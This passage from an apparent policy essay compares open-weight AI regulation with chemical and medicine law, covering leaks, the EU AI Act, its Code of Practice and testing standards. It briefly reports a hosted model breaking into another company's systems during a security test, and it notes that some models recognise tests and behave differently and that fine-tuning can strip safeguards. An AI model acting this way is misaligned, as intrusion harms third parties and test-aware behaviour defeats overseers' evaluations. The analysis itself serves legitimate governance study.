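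But repairing the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Someone has to correct each model separately, and its users then have to install the correction. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, describes how this works for Drupal, the open-source website software he founded. A security team keeps a reported weakness private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. Site owners have good reason to upgrade because the weakness threatens them, but someone who uses a model to harm others has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

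Changes made by outsiders can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that this can happen when well-meaning users fine-tune a model, and that standard tests often miss it. Repair by outsiders is therefore a good remedy for accidents, where recalls already work best, but a weak one for misuse.

The third reply is that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control, since they can still leak. LLaMA's release was restricted, but its weights leaked after a week. People can also get around a hosted model's safeguards or, in some cases, fine-tune it through the provider's own tools.

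The risk of leaks narrows the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights, but a possible leak still carries less expected damage than certain publication. If the hosted model in the example has a 10% chance of leaking, its expected damage rises from €2.5 million to about €7 million, still far below the €50 million for published weights. The test becomes worthwhile for the hosted model once the chance of a leak passes about 16%. A provider with poor security should arguably face the same checks as one that plans to publish.

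### Proposals for open-weight releases

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect and assess evidence about them and act if the risks grew. The argument was that the benefits were already visible, including competition, research and the ability to use a model without sending private data to its developer, while evidence of added risk was thin. The weakness is that monitoring can inform decisions about future models but can't help with one that is already public.

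President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July promoted open models. By the summer of 2026, officials were considering restricting Chinese open models. Buytaert reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. The administration then set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models that apparently leaves out open-weight models.

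In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls that exclusion a mistake. He opposes a general ban on open weights, but thinks that a developer's business decision to publish a model shouldn't exempt the model from testing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, broke into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why 1.2 should face less scrutiny than 1.1. If a model failed its review, he would ban it and enforce the ban through repositories and cloud companies.

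The point about Muse Spark is hard to answer. MacCarthy goes too far on enforcement when he writes that bad actors would have to use a platform like Hugging Face or a large American cloud company. They could share weights over BitTorrent and run a small model on a laptop. He is more convincing when he compares the ban to gun laws, which reduce harm without stopping every criminal. A ban would also work far better if it came before publication, because there would be no copies to find. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore companies, and hopes for an agreement with China on narrow technical risks.

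Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They also argue against treating all open-weight models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. No common standard existed at that time, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

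A developer could apply this by hosting a model first, then giving the weights to selected researchers, and publishing them only if no serious problem appeared. During the hosted stage, the developer can still switch the model off. The weights can leak during the research stage, as LLaMA's did. A good record as a hosted model is weak evidence of what people will do once they can remove the safeguards, so the developer would still need a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

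Publishing weights divides control among several parties, so Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and release decisions, repositories for a file's origin and integrity, app companies for what their products may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He once favoured a regulator for software modelled on the FDA, but now prefers the rules for cars, because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Car makers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer.

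He would let a government block a release only if there was clear evidence of two things:

- Publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools.
- Blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and would not just move the model to another country or website.

As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

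Buytaert and the Centre for Future Generations agree that publication is irreversible. But when the evidence about a new model is unclear, as it usually will be, Buytaert would let the developer publish and the Centre would make it wait. Buytaert's rule seems right for most models, since the harm from an ordinary model is limited and an unnecessary ban does harm too. The rule is harder to defend for the few most capable models, because a government would need clear evidence to block publication when evidence is scarcest. Only the developer can test those models before release, so it makes sense to require the developer to run the tests and share the results.

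Governments could also limit where people use models that are already public. MacCarthy notes that American start-ups and larger companies widely use Chinese open-weight models. One option would be to keep those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This avoids having to find copies, since the government knows its contractors and can check what they use. It would also make a later recall less disruptive. But it sorts models by country of origin, which is a crude substitute for testing them. An American open-weight model with a dangerous ability would still be allowed, and it would be just as hard to take back.

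## Existing rules for goods with many uses

Many regulated goods have several uses. A solvent can clean metal, thin paint or dissolve glue, and doctors sometimes prescribe a medicine for an illness that regulators never approved it for. Lawmakers have dealt with such goods for decades, so the law on dangerous products can handle more than fixed functions. But the rules for chemicals and medicines rely on someone knowing about each use and being able to prevent it, and often no one can do both for model weights.

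### How chemical suppliers learn about uses

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, dates from 2006. (The name stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals.) Suppliers have to assess the uses they know about, and customers can report others. For a hazardous solvent, the process works roughly like this:

1. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of the solvent a year registers it with the European Chemicals Agency and supplies data on its hazards. The agency requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.
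2. From 10 tonnes a year, the company also assesses each "identified use", which includes the uses it intends and any that a direct customer has reported to it in writing.
3. The company sends customers a safety data sheet with the conditions for safe use, such as a closed machine or gloves. The sheet also lists any uses it advises against.
4. A customer with a different use can report it, with enough detail for an assessment. The supplier must assess it before the next delivery or within a month, whichever is later.
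5. If the supplier can't support the use because of the danger to health or the environment, it gives the customer and the agency its reasons in writing. A customer that goes ahead anyway must normally do its own assessment and inform the agency.

The assessment combines what the supplier knows about the substance with an estimate of exposure:

risk ratio = estimated exposure ÷ highest exposure expected to cause no harm

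Suppose people can safely breathe air with up to 50 milligrams of the solvent per cubic metre. A worker at a closed cleaning machine breathes air with 10 milligrams, which gives a ratio of 0.2, so the supplier can support that use. A worker spraying by hand breathes air with 150 milligrams, which gives a ratio of 3, so the supplier has to find better precautions or advise against spraying. The supplier studies the hazard once and then only has to estimate exposure for each new use.

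Authorities can also restrict one use of a product and leave the others alone. The EU bars shops from selling consumers paint strippers that contain the solvent dichloromethane, and it bars most professionals from using them. Factories can still use them under set conditions.

REACH has weaknesses. Suppliers assess their own products, and the agency aims to check at least a fifth of registrations. Some customers don't want to tell a supplier what they are making, so the law lets them keep the use secret and do the assessment themselves.

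### A similar exchange for models

The AI Act already requires part of this exchange. Developers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on their models information about the models' abilities, limits and intended tasks. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, traces how this information passes from the developer to the firm that builds an AI system and then to the organisation that uses the system. Poor documents from the developer make the later assessments worse.

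Firms that build on a model have to give its developer much less information in return. Such a firm can complain to the Commission if the developer breaks the Act, but it has no right to have the developer assess a new use. Suppose the firm wants to offer a tool that answers pharmacists' questions about doses. Under a rule like the one in REACH, it would describe the users, the questions and the checks that staff make. The developer would then have a month to test the model for that use or advise against it.

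Developers would need a common way to describe uses, because a developer with 20,000 business customers could not test each customer's plans separately. Chemical companies handle this problem with standard codes for activities such as spraying and brushing. It would be harder to find a substitute for the risk ratio. A solvent is equally poisonous in every factory, but the danger of a model's answers depends on what people ask and what they do next, so the developer might have to measure the rate of dangerous answers again for each group of uses. Customers would also have a stronger reason than chemical companies' customers to keep their uses secret, since many developers sell products that compete with theirs.

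An open-weight release would break the exchange at the fourth step, because the developer often doesn't know its customers and never makes another delivery. A factory uses up its solvent and has to reorder, so the supplier can refuse each new order or attach new conditions to it. REACH also requires suppliers to send certain safety updates to everyone they supplied in the previous 12 months, but the developer of an open-weight model may have no list of who received it.

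The fifth step could still work for companies. A firm that built an app on downloaded weights would do its own assessment, as a factory does when its supplier won't support a use. Makers of medical software already do something similar. One standard requires them to assess any open-source software they include, and to do more analysis and testing if its documentation is inadequate (Pouget and Zuhdi 2024, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*).

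Private users would still fall outside the exchange, because REACH doesn't require consumers to report or assess their uses. Suppliers and authorities therefore have to decide in advance what is safe enough to sell to consumers.

REACH is also mainly about accidental exposure. For deliberate misuse, the EU has a separate regulation on chemicals that people can use to make explosives. For example, it bars the public from buying hydrogen peroxide above a concentration of 12% without a licence, and it requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A hosting provider could similarly check who its customers are before giving them access to a model's dangerous abilities. The developer of an open-weight model could check the people who download the file from it, but not those who get copies from someone else.

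### Medicines outside their approved uses

Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses and groups of patients, called indications. The maker has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks for each indication. Doctors may still prescribe the medicine off-label, for other purposes. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of the use of common medicines by American office-based doctors was off-label, and that most of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

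The history of fenfluramine shows how prescribing drugs for unapproved uses can go wrong and how doctors and regulators can respond. In the 1990s many American doctors prescribed it with phentermine for weight loss. Regulators had approved each drug but not the combination. In 1997 doctors reported heart-valve disease in 24 women who had taken both, and fenfluramine left the market that September, while phentermine stayed on sale. In 2020 American and European regulators approved fenfluramine again for a rare and severe form of epilepsy, on condition that patients have regular heart checks.

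Off-label use is tolerable partly because a licensed doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug. The doctor knows the patient's history and may be sued or lose their licence after a serious mistake. A lawyer or nurse who uses a chatbot at work can provide a similar safeguard. But for most people who ask a chatbot about their health or legal problems, no one checks the answer.

Medicine makers must also collect reports of side effects. In the EU, they have 15 days to report serious ones to the authorities, including those from off-label use. A company that hosts an AI model could in some ways know more than a medicine maker because it has users' conversations with the model, but it rarely learns what they did afterwards. The developer of downloaded weights usually has neither the conversations nor information about what users did next. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents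 only for the most advanced models, though a similar duty will later apply to high-risk systems.

The law also limits promotion. EU companies can't advertise a medicine for unapproved uses, and can't advertise prescription medicines to the public at all. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in the United States, partly for promoting an antidepressant for unapproved use in children. The Commission's draft high-risk guidelines would have a somewhat similar effect on chatbots, because a provider that promotes a high-risk use has to meet the rules for it.

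Even with all these safeguards, models would be harder to regulate this way than medicines. If a medicine damages the liver in people with arthritis, it will probably do so in people with migraine, so the original trials remain useful to a doctor who prescribes it off-label. A model's good record in translation, by contrast, is almost no help in predicting whether it will recommend safe doses of a medicine.

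### The AI Act's separate rules for models

The AI Act follows neither example, since it doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to assess each use or get approval for any of them. Lawmakers added a separate set of rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025), the debate over these rules almost derailed the Act because some governments, particularly those of France and Germany, didn't want to hold back their own start-ups.

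The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) quotes the main test: the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Other firms must also be able to build it into different products. Models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release don't count.

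Since "significant generality" is vague, the Commission's guidelines add a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

This leaves out some models that may be dangerous in one field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a large biology model that can design proteins. The Act's systemic-risk category covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised model might help someone cause great harm and still avoid those rules. The paper attributes this gap to both the Act's ambiguous definitions and the Commission's guidelines. The criticism seems fair, because the number of tasks a model can do is a poor guide to how dangerous its most harmful task is. REACH avoids this problem, since a substance with a single use still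 has to be registered.

The duties depend on the type of model:

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | The same, if it qualifies as open-source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for authorities and for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes, even if open-source |

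A systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to matters such as public health and security. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

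The formula given earlier, 6*ND*, estimates how much computation a model's training takes. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so it is probably general-purpose but below the threshold for the presumption. A model with 405 billion weights trained on the same text needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. If a company published both under a qualifying open-source licence, it would have to test only the larger one for systemic risks, unless the Commission designated the smaller one too.

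The threshold is a little like the tonnages in REACH, because both are easy to measure and only roughly related to danger. Tonnage is a rough indicator of how many people might come into contact with a chemical, and computing power is a rough indicator of what a model can do. The Act also uses a measure closer to tonnage, the number of registered business users. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it presumes a large reach if the model has at least 10,000 of these users in the EU. They are much easier to count for a hosted model than for weights that people have copied.

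The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that single numerical thresholds abandon the Act's original approach of judging AI systems by their context, regardless of the technology they use. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024) also considers the general-purpose category inconsistent with risk-based regulation. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) criticizes the Act more broadly for turning systemic risk into a flexible legal category without resolving the uncertainty about it.

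These criticisms are mostly right, but an authority has to decide which models to examine before it knows their risks, and a threshold helps it do that. The authority should not assume that a model below the threshold is safe, especially since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for systemic risk in only a few lines. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

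The safety chapter requires a developer to examine at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with serious cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the developer defines levels of risk and decides in advance which it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and gives the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. It must also report serious incidents, and must do so within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

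Providers don't have to sign the Code, but signing makes compliance easier to show. Under Article 55, reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, providers can rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for complying with the law. A provider that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code largely leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says the Code requires measurable risk levels and thresholds but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system. Two developers could therefore follow the Code, get the same test results and reach different decisions about release.

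It also treats published weights differently. Developers have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them. Protecting public weights from theft would be pointless, but the rule lets developers end a costly duty by publishing, which gives everyone access to the weights the duty was meant to protect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers to fine providers and request recalls are now in force, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out how it can also inspect a model. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, and can get as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are testing.

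The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether they have had contracts with it in the previous 12 months. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks a binding promise or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

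The Commission's powers matter most for hosted models, where the provider otherwise decides what outsiders see. An inspector can buy a kettle from a shop and test it without the maker's help, and can do much the same with published weights.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. The AI Office can therefore examine the weights and the app together when a developer sells its own chatbot. If another firm builds a tutoring app on the model, a national authority normally supervises the app and may need the AI Office's help to learn about the weights.

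The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider under these rules as of early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will apply them.

### Whether this is still product safety law

Almada describes the EU AI Act as regulating two kinds of product, AI systems and general-purpose models. For both, it sets conditions that a provider must meet to access the EU market. The AI Office has powers over models similar to those that national authorities have over other products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that terms such as "placing on the market", "provider" and "substantial modification" get their legal meaning from the EU's general framework for product rules.

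Kaminski and Selbst agree that product safety is at the core of the Act, but they think the rules for general-purpose models depart from it. They say lawmakers imitated some of the Act's existing concepts but attached them to different institutions and enforcement methods. They think the biggest difference is probably that the Act treats these models as a cross-border matter and has the EU supervise them centrally instead of relying on national authorities. Models also don't go through a conformity assessment. For a kettle, the maker checks the product against the legal requirements before selling it, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark. Kaminski and Selbst find it odd that the Act presumes general-purpose AI is "in conformity" if it follows certain standards, although nothing requires it to be in conformity.

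The Code supports their view, because many of its rules concern how a company runs itself, which is more familiar to bank supervisors than to product inspectors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that it is effective. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture".

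Product safety law sometimes examines companies as well. Makers of medical devices, for instance, need a quality management system, which covers matters such as staff training and complaints. But the purpose of that system is to ensure that every device meets the requirements for the device itself. A kettle that exceeds an electrical limit is unlawful however carefully its maker behaved. The AI Act sets no comparable limit for a model. A model that could help someone make a weapon may be lawful if its provider has properly assessed the risk and reduced it enough.

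Almada is therefore right about how market access and supervision work, while Kaminski and Selbst are right about what the duties require. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) call the Act as a whole a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that this mix can fail if it doesn't account for the differences between the two traditions. The rules for models seem to add a third tradition, the supervision of companies whose mistakes could harm many people at once.

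The label could affect compensation, because the 2024 Directive's presumption for broken safety rules applies only to product requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Suppose a provider doesn't test its model for help with biological weapons, and someone uses the model to start an outbreak. A victim would say that the provider broke a safety requirement, and the provider would reply that the Act regulates its conduct, not the product. The victim has the better argument, because the duty to reduce systemic risks exists to prevent this kind of harm. She could not rely on a missing copyright policy, or on the systemic-risk duties if a chatbot had given her the wrong dose of a medicine.

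### What a standard for models could measure

A harmonised standard could supply the missing requirements for the product. Pouget and Zuhdi say these requirements should be "objectively verifiable", so that two laboratories testing the same product would reach the same result. Their example is the EU's specifications for medical tests, which set the number of experiments, who carries them out and the score a test must reach. For the main HIV screening tests, the maker must run the test on at least 5,000 samples from ordinary blood donors and get no more than 0.5% false positives.

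It is much harder to write this kind of specification for a general-purpose model. Engineers can divide ordinary software into parts and check each one, but Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine learning systems to the human body, which people can assess only through extensive testing. Without a particular use in mind, testers also tend to look for generic problems, such as hate speech or leaked personal data. A standard could still measure several things:

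| What to measure | Possible test | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a named use | The share of dangerous answers to a secret set of questions | Useful, but the provider must repeat it after changes | Useful for that exact file |
| Dangerous abilities | Performance on difficult tasks with the safeguards removed | Useful, especially if the weights might leak | The most important test |
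| Strength of safeguards | How long a skilled team needs to get round them | Useful | Of little use against people who can remove them |
| Protection from theft | Attempts by experts to steal the weights | Useful | Pointless after release |

The first test is closest to an ordinary product standard, but it covers only the uses someone has named. Tests of dangerous abilities don't need a named use, so they suit general-purpose models better. But their results are less stable, because the same weights can do more when someone connects them to better tools. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A standard would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the skill of the testers, and the results would still show only what people could get the model to do at the time.

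Someone would also have to decide how much risk a model can pose and still pass. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the members of CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write most European standards, were reluctant to do this for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. Engineers can measure how much a model helps someone who wants to make a weapon, but deciding how much help is acceptable is a political choice. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could write some specifications itself. This might also be quicker, since standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update, by which time a developer may have replaced its model many times.
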